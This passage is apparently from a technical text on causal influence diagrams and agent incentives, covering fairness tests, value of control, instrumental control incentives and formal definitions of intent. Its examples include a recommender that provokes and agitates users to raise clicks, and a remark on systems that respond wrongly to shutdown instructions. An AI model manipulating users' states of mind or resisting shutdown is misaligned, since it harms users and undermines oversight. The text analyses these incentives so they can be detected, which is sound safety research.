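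To prove soundness, suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision. Some optimal policy ignores all the non-requisite observations, so under that policy a change in $X$ could affect the decision only through a requisite observation. Since there is no such path, no change in $X$ alters the decision. A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to $X$, so this one policy is enough to rule it out.

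The completeness proof reuses the game in which the agent has to match a hidden sign, and makes $X$ a switch on the signal. Normally $X$ is 1, so the signal passes through unchanged and every optimal policy matches the sign every time. Setting $X$ to 0 erases the signal, so the decision can match the sign only by chance and must change in some cases. Because $X$ never varies in this model unless someone interferes with it, observing it would be worth nothing, even though every optimal policy responds to it.

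### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat students differently because of race or gender. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this imagined cohort, race influences which school a student attends, the school determines the quality of the student's education, and education determines the grade. Gender has no effect on any of these. The diagram has these paths:

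- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The high school is a requisite observation because it is connected to accuracy through education and grade even when the prediction is fixed. Gender is connected to accuracy only through the prediction, so the minimal reduction drops the link from gender to the prediction. The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though gender is an input to the model and race is not.

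This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size, A and B, and two schools, North and South. In group A, 80% of students attend North, and in group B, 80% attend South. At university, 70% of North's students get a high grade, compared with 30% of South's. The model predicts whether a student's grade will be high or low, and scores 1 if it is right.

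| What the model observes about school and race | Best expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Race only | 0.62 |
| School, with or without race | 0.7 |

The best model that is given each student's school predicts "high" for everyone from North and "low" for everyone from South. It therefore predicts a high grade for 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

Everitt and colleagues fix this by removing the model's access to the high school. No directed path then leads from race to the prediction, and the response incentive disappears. In this example, accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

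The redesign removes the response incentive on race but gives race value of information. While the model sees the school, learning a student's race would add nothing, because race affects grades only through the school. Once the school is hidden, learning race is worth $0.62 - 0.5 = 0.12$. A designer who checked only for response incentives, or only for value of information, would get a misleading picture of one of these systems.

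### Counterfactual fairness

The response incentive is closely tied to a definition of fairness that Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed in 2017. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to a sensitive attribute if changing that attribute would not change the probability of any decision about a person, given everything the agent observed about them. If $a$ is the person's actual attribute, $a'$ any other value and $\mathrm{pa}_D$ the agent's observations, this means that

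$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'}=d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D,a)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D=d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D,a)$$

for every decision $d$.

Take a student from group B who attended South and is predicted a low grade by the model. What would have happened to this student in group A depends on how the schools fill their places. Suppose each student draws a random number between 0 and 1, and goes to North if it is below 0.8 (for group A) or below 0.2 (for group B). This student's number must have been at least 0.2, so in group A they would have gone to North with probability $(0.8-0.2)/(1-0.2)=0.75$. Their chance of a "high" prediction would have been 75% instead of zero, so the model is counterfactually unfair.

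Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and that policy is fair. The converse is harder to prove because a fair policy can randomise and still respond to the attribute. For example, a model might flip a coin for every student and predict "high" on heads for North but on tails for South. The probabilities are the same for both schools, but the prediction for any given flip depends on the school. The proof replaces such a policy with one that considers the options the random policy sometimes chose and always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. The new policy is still optimal, and it no longer responds to the attribute.

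Under an older test from Kusner and colleagues, a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision, making the attribute an ancestor of the decision. In the original grade predictor, both race and gender are ancestors of the prediction. The model could therefore be unfair in either respect, but only unfairness by race is incentivised.

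The older test is still useful because it covers every policy, not only the optimal ones. A model that learned a chance pattern in its training data might use gender even though doing so wouldn't make its predictions more accurate. In this diagram, deleting the link from gender prevents that mistake without reducing accuracy.

### Is every such influence unfair?

Some critics find counterfactual fairness too strict. Kilbertus and colleagues argued in 2017 that an attribute's influence can be acceptable when it passes through a feature that is reasonable to use. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a system that estimates a driver's accident risk from marital status and home address. In their toy diagram, race influences where people live, and address influences the rate of recorded accidents. Race has a response incentive, but someone might reply that address is reasonable to consider.

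One way to allow for this is to hold some variables fixed in the counterfactual. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) fixes the outcome's direct causes, other than the sensitive attribute. In its recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender may change their given name but not their education, because education directly affects job performance. The result of this rule depends on how detailed the diagram is. In the grade predictor, the direct cause of the grade is education, so changing a student's race could still change the school, and the model would count as unfair. If the designer left out education and drew an arrow from school to grade, the rule would hold the school fixed and the same model would count as fair.

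Another approach looks at what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. Everitt and colleagues (2019) develop it using graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Bickel and colleagues reported in 1975 that Berkeley admitted a higher proportion of men than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Pearl argued that the university was not discriminating, since gender affected admission only through the applicant's choice of department. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumes the university used department choice to fit the right number of students into each department. It could instead have lowered admission rates in the departments women preferred in order to admit fewer women.

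They model the two possibilities as two universities. Both want good students and base decisions on the same data, so the causal path from gender through department choice to admission is identical. The first also wants to fill its departments correctly, while the second covertly wants a particular gender balance. Learning an applicant's gender would not help the first university, but it might help the second, which may be using department choice to infer gender. If so, it is guilty of treating applicants differently because of their sex. Value of information distinguishes these two cases, but response incentive does not, because gender can affect admissions at both universities.

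Chiappa's *path-specific* version of counterfactual fairness addresses the same problem, but people must label each causal path as fair or unfair. Everitt and colleagues replace that judgement with knowledge of the objective. They concede that an outsider may not be able to discover a university's real objective, but the developer of a machine-learning system knows what they are training it to maximise.

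Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests, so that a decision counts as having an incentive for unfairness only if the sensitive attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. By this standard, the accident predictor would have no incentive for unfairness by race, because race adds no information once the address is known. It would also have none by age, because age is informative about accidents but has no path to the prediction.

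The combined test is very permissive. The grade predictor would pass both before and after the redesign, including the version that predicts high grades for four times as many students in group A as in group B. A system does fail if it uses one feature as imperfect evidence of the attribute itself, as the calorie system uses step count to estimate activity.

### Unfairness that training adds

Knowing the objective is not always enough to tell whether a path is harmless. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, study systems that are trained only to reproduce outcomes in their data, and ask when the predictions differ between groups by more than the outcomes do. They call the excess *introduced* unfairness. For an outcome $Y$, a prediction $\hat Y$ and two groups $a_0$ and $a_1$, they define

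$$\text{gap}(V)=\mathbb{E}(V\mid a_1)-\mathbb{E}(V\mid a_0),\qquad \text{introduced gap}=|\text{gap}(\hat Y)|-|\text{gap}(Y)|.$$

In one example, a model predicts whether applicants will pass a hiring test from their degree alone. 80% of the men studied maths and 80% of the women studied statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. If the model's score counts only whether each prediction is right or wrong, the best policy is to predict that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails, which widens the gap between men's and women's predicted pass rates to 0.6. With mean squared error as the training loss, the best predictions are 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap stays at 0.012.

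For some losses, such as mean squared error, the best prediction is the expected outcome. Ashurst and colleagues show that under these losses, a diagram can admit an incentive to introduce a gap only if the sensitive attribute passes the test for value of information and is not an input to the model.

Their music example shows why. A model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from the result of an initial test. Equal numbers of men and women take the course, half of each group has high aptitude, and the final test is unbiased. People with high aptitude pass it 95% of the time, and people with low aptitude 5% of the time. In the initial test, however, all of the high-aptitude men pass but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. (People with low aptitude pass 5% of the time, whatever their gender.) A model that can't see gender cannot correct for this bias. The arithmetic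 gives these best predictions under mean squared error:

| Applicant | Gender hidden | Gender visible |
|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Woman who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Average for women | 0.48 | 0.5 |

Showing the model each applicant's gender removes the gap between the averages. But it slightly lowers the prediction for women who passed, and Ashurst and colleagues note that those women may reasonably object. The model is still not counterfactually fair, because gender affects the initial test result and so has a response incentive in both versions. If a university needs a yes-or-no decision, applying a cut-off to the predictions can also bring the gap back.

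Another of their examples is directly relevant to the Berkeley case. A model learns to imitate human reviewers who score CVs. The reviewers give maths and statistics degrees 5 points each, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. The model sees only the degree. Because 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, it best imitates the reviewers by scoring maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4. It therefore penalises statistics for being popular with women, which the reviewers never did, even though the path from gender through degree to score looks legitimate because a degree is a reasonable thing to consider.

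In this example, the overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so someone who compared only the averages would see an improvement. Ashurst and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect along each path separately. They also warn that suppressing an unfair path during training may push its effect onto a path that people have labelled fair.

Their graphical tests can only rule such incentives out, so they also used simulations to check how often a warning is correct. They generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the conditions for an introduced gap under a right-or-wrong score, and found a gap larger than 0.01 in 20% of them. Under the better-behaved losses, the figure was 16%. For this kind of incentive, a warning from the graph alone is usually a false alarm or concerns a very small effect. These rates may not hold for real systems, which are not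 randomly generated, but a designer who gets a warning should check the data before giving up a useful input.

### Removing an input as a safeguard

The most direct way to protect a sensitive fact is to cut every path that carries information about it to the decision. Hiding the fact itself may achieve nothing, as with the grade predictor, which was never given race. The designer has to find the requisite observations downstream of the sensitive fact and remove their links to the decision.

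Removing one observation reduces the model's expected performance by, by definition, that observation's value of information. For the high school this is 0.2, the model's entire advantage over guessing. If that drop is too large, changing the loss function may partly fix the problem with a smaller drop. With mean squared error and access to the school, the model would predict 0.7 for North and 0.3 for South. Its average predictions for the two groups would be 0.62 and 0.38, the same as their actual rates of high grades. It would still be counterfactually unfair, but it would no longer exaggerate the difference between the groups.

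Removing one input can also make another useful. Suppose the application form includes a postcode that depends on race and matches it 90% of the time, but otherwise has no connection with schools or grades. While the model has the school as an input, the postcode is useless. Without the school, the model can use the postcode to predict race, and race to predict the school, which raises its accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.6. This restores the response incentive on race through an input that was correctly dismissed in the original analysis, so the designer has to repeat the test after each removal.

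This works only if the diagram includes the postcode and its connection with race. Everitt and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that a system may gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations. They suggest using value of information to check for this danger early. In the redesigned grade predictor, race has positive value of information, so the predictor would benefit from using any overlooked proxy for it.

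The response test can miss a proxy even when it is in the diagram. If a family's region of origin influenced both race and postcode, no directed path would run from race to the prediction. Changing a student's race would then not change the postcode, so the model would be counterfactually fair, even though its predictions could differ between racial groups as much as before. Ashurst and colleagues' test for introduced gaps would flag this case because it looks for any open path between the attribute and a requisite input.

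### Responses that a designer wants

The same test can show whether a system has a reason to notice something it should notice. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which an AI system should respond to. Carey makes the same point about shutdown instructions and calls the desired behaviour obedience.

A diagram admits a response incentive on the instruction only if the instruction is a requisite observation or influences one. An observation is requisite if it can provide information about the system's objective that the other observations do not. If the objective depends only on things the system already observes, the instruction adds nothing, so the minimal reduction drops its link to the decision, and at least one optimal policy ignores the instruction.

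A response incentive also doesn't guarantee the right response. The definition requires only that the instruction change the decision in some case, so a system that worked faster when told to stop would satisfy it. A later section uses games about shutdown to discuss the further conditions needed for obedience.

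## Which parts of the world would the agent gain from influencing?

Suppose the calorie system could change one thing about the world besides its own recommendation. It might make people more active, or make their trackers more accurate. The *value of control* of a variable is the gain in best achievable expected utility from also choosing how that variable behaves. As with value of information, we compare two versions of the decision problem. In one, the agent chooses only its policy. In the other, it also chooses a soft intervention on the variable $X$, which is a new rule for how $X$ depends on its parents and on chance. Write $g^X$ for the new rule, $\mathcal{U}$ for total utility and $\mathcal{U}_{g^X}$ for total utility once the new rule is in force. Then

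$$\mathrm{VoC}(X)=\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\mathcal{U}_{g^X}]-\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\mathcal{U}\,].$$

The value of influencing a variable is never negative, because the agent can keep the variable's old rule. Everitt and colleagues (2019) call a positive value an *intervention incentive*.

The idea of value of control comes from decision analysis. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, recall that causality was long "taboo" in that field, even though many causal concepts are foundational to it. Value of control, unlike value of information, needs a fully causal diagram because it depends on what else would change if the agent changed the variable.

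### The fitness tracker again

As before, expected fitness is the chance that the recommendation suits the person, and the step count is right 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time with the good firmware version. Here is what the system would gain from controlling each variable.

| What the system also controls | Best expected fitness | Value of control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | |
| Step count, made to match activity exactly | 1 | 0.2 |
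| Physical activity, fixed at one level | 1 | 0.2 |
| Firmware, always the good version | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Distance estimate, in any way | 0.8 | 0 |

The step count shows why the definition uses soft interventions. The gain comes from changing how the count responds to activity. Forcing the count to a constant, say 10,000 steps for everybody, would leave the system with no information about anyone's activity, and expected fitness would fall to 0.5.

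The agent chooses its policy and the new rule together, so it can adapt to the change. A step counter that was always wrong would be worth as much as one that was always right, because the system could do the opposite of what the counter suggested. With response incentives, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, the intervention comes after the agent has settled on its policy, so the policy can't adapt. A system that kept trusting an always-wrong counter would score zero.

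The system gains 0.2 by fixing everyone's activity at the same level, whether that means they never exercise or always do. The invented objective rewards it for matching intake to activity, which it can do perfectly with one recommendation if everyone is equally active. Someone who had assumed that a "fitness" objective would favour exercise could discover the mistake this way.

The system would gain nothing from controlling the distance estimate. A soft intervention can change only how the estimate depends on variables that already have arrows into it, so at best it would make the estimate an exact copy of the step count, which the system already sees. If the system saw only the distance estimate, the same change would raise expected fitness from 0.74 to 0.8.

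### The test on the graph

A diagram with one decision admits positive value of control for $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. (A utility node counts as having a path to itself, since an agent would trivially gain from setting its own score.) Decision analysts had known since 1986 that $X$ must be an ancestor of a utility node. Everitt and colleagues tightened this condition by first deleting the links from useless observations. In the full tracker diagram, the distance estimate is an ancestor of fitness because an arrow runs from it to the recommendation. The minimal reduction removes that arrow, leaving no directed path from the estimate to fitness.

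The proof of soundness in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper starts from the fact that a soft intervention on $X$ adds no arrows to the diagram. Non-requisite observations therefore stay non-requisite, so some policy that is optimal under the intervention ignores them all. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ cannot affect the utility of this policy. The policy would achieve the same utility without the intervention, so the agent gains nothing from intervening. For completeness, the proof shows that every diagram whose minimal reduction does have such a path is compatible with a model in which the intervention either controls a utility node directly or gives the agent more useful information for its decision.

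These two cases give the agent different reasons for wanting control. If a directed path from $X$ to utility avoids the decision, as the arrow from activity to fitness does, the agent may gain from *direct control* of the outcome. If the path runs through the decision, the agent may gain from *better information*. This second gain also requires a second path between $X$ and utility that is open given the decision and the observations, because otherwise a better signal would give the agent no information about utility. The firmware version has both a directed path to fitness through the step count and the recommendation, and the open path through the step count and activity that also made it worth observing.

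One variable can offer both kinds of gain. If a firmware update also prompted people to get up and walk around, controlling the firmware would both improve the count and change activity directly. The distinction matters to a designer because an agent that improves its own instruments is usually less worrying than one that changes the things they measure. With the numbers above, the calorie system would gain 0.2 either way, so it would have no preference between the two.

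### When knowing and controlling come apart

Information can travel along an arrow in either direction, but influence only travels forwards. Wet ground is evidence of rain, but hosing the ground will not make it rain. The value of observing a variable can therefore differ from the value of influencing it, and Everitt and colleagues extend the tracker example to show both ways this can happen.

Now add a variable for the skill of the tracker's designer, which matters only through its effect on the firmware. If the system already knows exactly which firmware version each tracker has, it gains nothing from also knowing the designer's skill. With the earlier numbers, such a system is right 92% of the time, but this would rise to 95% if a better designer had shipped only good versions. The designer's skill therefore has a value of control of 0.03 and no value of information.

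The other new variable is dirty gym clothes, a side effect of some kinds of exercise. By observing them, the system could detect activity that the step count may have missed, especially if the person takes the tracker off at the gym. If dirty clothes matched activity 90% of the time, with errors independent of the step counter's, observing them would be worth 0.1. But controlling them is worth nothing, because dirtying someone's clothes won't make them fitter.

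This changes if the system gains access to the laundry basket. The clothes would then be a requisite observation, with a directed path from them through the recommendation to fitness, so the system would gain from making them a more reliable sign of exercise. A new input can therefore give an agent a reason to influence something it previously had no reason to influence.

### Wishes and abilities

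Value of control measures how much an agent would gain from setting a variable, whether or not it can influence that variable. Carey and colleagues object in their 2020 paper that this can overstate the incentives that shape the agent's behaviour. For example, an opponent's immediate resignation has a high value of control for a chess program, even if nothing the program can do will bring it about.

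Value of control is still useful because an agent may have more ways of influencing things than its designer drew. If a variable has no value of control, an optimal agent would not gain from influencing it even if it found a way. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that a particular sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the console run arbitrary code. A diagram drawn from the game's rules would have no arrow from the player's moves to the game's code, but if the code had a high value of control, the designer would have reason to check for a missing arrow. (A later section looks at agents that tamper with their own reward.) The designer can safely leave out arrows to variables that no decision can affect, such as the strength of gravity, even if changing them would be useful.

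To predict whether an agent will use the decision it actually has to influence a variable, an analyst needs to ask both whether the decision can affect the variable and whether that effect matters to the agent's utility.

### Effects that travel through one variable

To find out whether an agent would gain from influencing a variable, the 2020 paper isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through that variable. Giving the agent full control of the variable would only measure value of control again. In the paper's lecture example, putting the lecture online affects attendance, and it may also affect test results directly, since students can rewatch it. Suppose the lecturer keeps the lecture offline. We can ask what the test results would have been with the lecture still offline but attendance at the level an online lecture would have produced. The difference from the actual results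 is due to attendance alone.

This is a *nested counterfactual*, meaning a counterfactual whose intervention is itself the result of another one. Write $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for total utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else follows from the decision the agent really makes. In a structural causal influence model, the calculation has two passes:

1. Take one setting $\varepsilon$ of the private random inputs, set the decision to $d$, and read off the resulting value $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$.
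2. Go back to the agent's actual policy with the same inputs, set $X$ to $x$, and read off the utility. This gives $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon)=\mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon)$.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. They then ask whether the agent's choice for the first copy affects utility.

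An *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ is present if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that the agent might make and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

This wording follows the 2020 paper, which calls the concept a control incentive. The 2021 paper uses the same inequality but calls it an instrumental control incentive, after *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. Statisticians who study how causes work through intermediate steps call the difference between the two sides of the inequality a natural indirect effect.

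A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If no directed path runs from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ for every $d$. If no directed path runs from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ has no effect on utility. In either case, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Conversely, any diagram with such a path admits the incentive, because we can let the decision be 0 or 1, have each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every other variable to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would be 0.

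The test can use the original diagram without deleting any links, because the deletions matter only for paths that enter the decision. A directed path that leaves the only decision cannot return to it.

In the lecture example, attendance and test performance meet the criterion. Student illness affects attendance but fails because the lecturer can't control it. Reviews of the lecturer's recent paper fail because putting a lecture online won't change them and they don't affect test performance. In the tracker diagram, only fitness meets the criterion. If eating more gave people the energy to exercise the next day, the diagram would need a separate node for the next day's activity, with an arrow from calorie intake and another to future fitness. That node would also meet the criterion.

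The test is useful for comparing ways of training an agent. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement-learning method of that name, applies it to an agent that acts in a sequence of steps. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses each action to increase all the rewards that follow, so each action has an instrumental control incentive on the current state and reward and on all later states and rewards. A MONA agent considers only the immediate reward and an approval score for that step. Its actions still affect later states, but those states are not on a path to its objective for the step, so the incentive covers only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval score.

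### A recommender that provokes its users

Social media gives the best-known example. A system selects posts to show a user, and its objective is clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. Carey and colleagues cite a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system like this may change people so as to make them more predictable. The diagram in the 2021 paper has these paths:

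- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks

The system also observes a model of the user's original opinions. Both the original opinions and the model have possible value of control, because the system might gain if users had started with different opinions or if it had a better model of them. Neither can have an instrumental control incentive, because posts shown today can't alter the opinions users had yesterday. Influenced opinions and clicks can both have one.

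This invented illustration shows what the incentive amounts to in numbers. The system can show a neutral post or a provocative one, and the user is either calm or agitated when deciding whether to click. Provocative posts always agitate the user, and neutral ones never do. The click rates are:

| Post | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Provocative | 0.25 | 0.50 |

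A neutral post leaves the user calm and gets a click rate of 0.30. A provocative post agitates the user and gets 0.50, so the optimal policy is to provoke. To test whether agitating the user helps produce the higher click rate, we keep the provocative post but hold the user's opinion where a neutral post would have left it. The click rate then falls to 0.25, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

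Switching from neutral to provocative posts raises the click rate by 0.20. Provocative posts are slightly less attractive to a calm user, which lowers the rate by 0.05, but they also agitate the user, which raises it by 0.25. In this example, the system would have no reason to show provocative posts if they did not change the user's state of mind.

This conclusion depends on the figure of 0.25, which the system's logs would not contain. Provocative posts always agitate users, so the logs would have no cases of a calm user looking at one. An analyst would have to obtain the figure through an experiment that keeps users calm in some other way, or by making assumptions about how opinions work. The graph test avoids this problem because it needs no click rates, but it shows only that the incentive is possible.

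### Reading an instrumental control incentive

The recommender's opinion variable has an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. If the system could set opinions directly, it would make users agitated and show them provocative posts, which earns 0.50. It already earns that much through its existing decision, so additional control would add nothing. On the graph, every variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the one for value of control, and the 2021 paper presents the first concept as a refinement of the second. In a particular model, though, value of control can be zero for a variable that the agent is manipulating, so an analyst who had estimated only value of control would have missed the problem here.

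The definition also requires only that the two expected utilities differ, and doesn't specify which is larger. Suppose agitation put users off, so that provocative posts had a click rate of 0.50 among calm users and only 0.40 among agitated ones, while neutral posts had 0.30 among calm users and 0.20 among agitated ones. Provoking users would still be optimal, at 0.40 against 0.30 for neutral posts that leave them calm. Holding opinion at calm would raise the click rate to 0.50, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though agitation now lowers the click rate. The name suggests that the agent is using the variable as a tool, which is too strong for cases like this one.

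Most instrumental control incentives are harmless. A lecturer is supposed to care about attendance, and a recommender with no incentive to influence clicks would be useless. The test finds everything that lies between a decision and its payoff, and a person has to judge which of those things the agent should leave alone. The diagram also doesn't show how strong each incentive is, a limitation that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

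Carey and colleagues also point out that finding no incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose a recommender had no incentive to influence opinions but did have one to influence how long people stay on the site, and that agitated people stay longer. It would probably choose the same posts as before. The test also ignores side effects, so it can miss variables that a system predictably changes but has no use for. A later section covers impact incentives, which include side effects, and ways a designer might change the recommender's objective.

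### Did the system intend it?

To say that the first recommender provokes people *in order to* agitate them is to make a claim about intention, which matters for blame and legal responsibility. No formal definition of intention is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in a standard textbook on multi-agent systems, described the attempt to define intention as "the road to hell".

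One group of definitions avoids questions about states of mind and asks only about the reasons for a choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had the action made no difference to it. To apply this, fix the outcome at the value the action would have given it, and see whether some other action becomes at least as good. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would start the fire just the same, so he does not intend to destroy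 the car, even though he knows it will happen. (Some legal systems also recognise *indirect* intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. These definitions leave it out.)

The simple version fails when people have several reasons for acting, as they often do. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each benefit is worth 1 to her and the donation costs 1.5, so that donating leaves her 1.5 better off. If one benefit were guaranteed without a donation, keeping her money would be worth only 1 and she would still donate, so no single benefit passes the test. If two were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 2, and she would stop. Both papers therefore look for sets of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if all of them were guaranteed, and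 require that no smaller set would do. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't donate in order to get it, because it belongs to no such set.

The answer can depend on what the action is compared with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Daniel can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme has an overhead of 1, so he picks the first, which is worth $5+4-1=8$. If 5 schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second, which would then be worth $5+5-1=9$. So compared with the second programme, he intends to support only the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics, because he would do nothing if both were guaranteed,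 which would be worth 9, but not if only one were, which would be worth 5 or 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst choose the set of alternatives, and suggest doing nothing as a natural default.

### From variables to outcomes

Intending to affect a variable is different from intending a particular result. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition, under which an agent intends to *bring about* an outcome if it intends to affect the variable and the outcome is the best of those its action could produce.

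Ward and colleagues show that the 2018 definition gives the wrong result for a recommender that maximises watch time. The system shows addictive videos, and users watch them. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest score, although the system has no influence over when people fall asleep. Under the definition, the system intends to bring about watching only when the user is asleep, since that is the best possible outcome, so it doesn't intend the watching that it causes by showing addictive videos.

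Ward and colleagues define intention for outcomes in particular cases. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given case if guaranteeing that outcome, there and perhaps in some other cases, would make an alternative policy just as good, and no smaller set of guarantees would be enough. By this definition, the agent does not intentionally cause the sleeping user to "watch", because that user would have "watched" under any policy. They also prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

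The definition includes the words "in the agent's own model" because intention depends on what the agent believes. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to cause it by running over that pedestrian. Applying the definition therefore requires a diagram of the agent's beliefs, which is hard to obtain for a machine-learning system.

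Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version based on behaviour, in which they guarantee the outcome in the real environment and check whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for choosing the original policy. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that stays optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. For less capable systems, a change of behaviour is weaker evidence, because it may also come from confusion.

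### Adding control and taking it away

All of these definitions add a guarantee to an alternative policy and ask whether it catches up with the one that the agent chose. Carey calls this *additive* intent and proposes a mirror image, *subtractive* intent, which takes an effect away from the chosen policy and asks whether it falls to the level of the alternative. Let $\pi^*$ be the chosen policy, $\pi'$ a worse one, and $Z$ a set of variables. Write $\mathcal{U}_{Z_\pi}$ for utility when the variables in $Z$ behave as they would under policy $\pi$. The two conditions are

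$$\text{additive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi^*}}]\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}\,],\qquad \text{subtractive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi'}}]\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,\mathcal{U}\,],$$

and in each case $Z$ must have no smaller subset that would do.

In the table of click rates, the additive and subtractive tests have different results for agitation. For the additive test, suppose users would be agitated whatever the system did. A neutral post would then have a click rate of 0.40, still below the 0.50 for a provocative one, so the system would keep provoking. Agitation by itself is therefore not a sufficient reason for the policy, and the system has no additive intent to influence opinion. For the subtractive test, suppose provocative posts left users calm. Their click rate would be 0.25, below the 0.30 for neutral posts, so the system would switch to neutral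 posts. It therefore has subtractive intent to influence opinion.

Both answers are defensible, since agitation is necessary for the policy to be worthwhile but not sufficient. For someone worried about manipulation, the subtractive answer seems more useful. Under the additive test, a system whose entire advantage comes from agitating people would count as having no intent to agitate them, because it would also serve provocative posts to an audience that was already agitated. If agitated users clicked on neutral posts at a rate of 0.55 instead of 0.40, both tests would indicate intent.

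Carey notes that subtractive intent is the closer of the two to an instrumental control incentive, because both are defined by taking the optimal policy and altering its effect on one variable. The incentive requires only that the alteration change expected utility, while subtractive intent requires it to remove the policy's entire advantage. In the version where agitation puts users off, the incentive is present, but neither kind of intent is. The incentive also concerns the actual environment and all optimal policies in it, while intent concerns the one policy the agent chose, judged by the agent's own beliefs.

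Despite these differences, the definitions share one graphical test. Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an agent to intentionally cause an outcome of $X$ only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to utility, and that every diagram with such a path allows it under some choice of numbers. Carey extends the result to subtractive intent. The test is therefore most useful when the diagram has no such path, because then the system did not influence $X$ on purpose under any of these definitions. If there is a path, the definitions may disagree, and we have to examine the numbers.

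Researchers have begun to apply these definitions in ethics. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' version to separate deception from accidentally misleading someone, but assesses intent at the level of design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This significantly changes the test, from why the system chose its policy to, in effect, why people built the system as they did. The two tests can give very different results for the recommender, since its designers may have wanted only clicks and never thought about agitation.

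### Four tests side by side

The table sets out the four incentives covered so far, for a diagram with one decision $D$. The last column lists the variables that pass each test in the five-variable tracker diagram (activity, step count, distance estimate, calorie intake and fitness).

| Incentive on $X$ | What it means | The diagram admits it if and only if | Passes in the tracker diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
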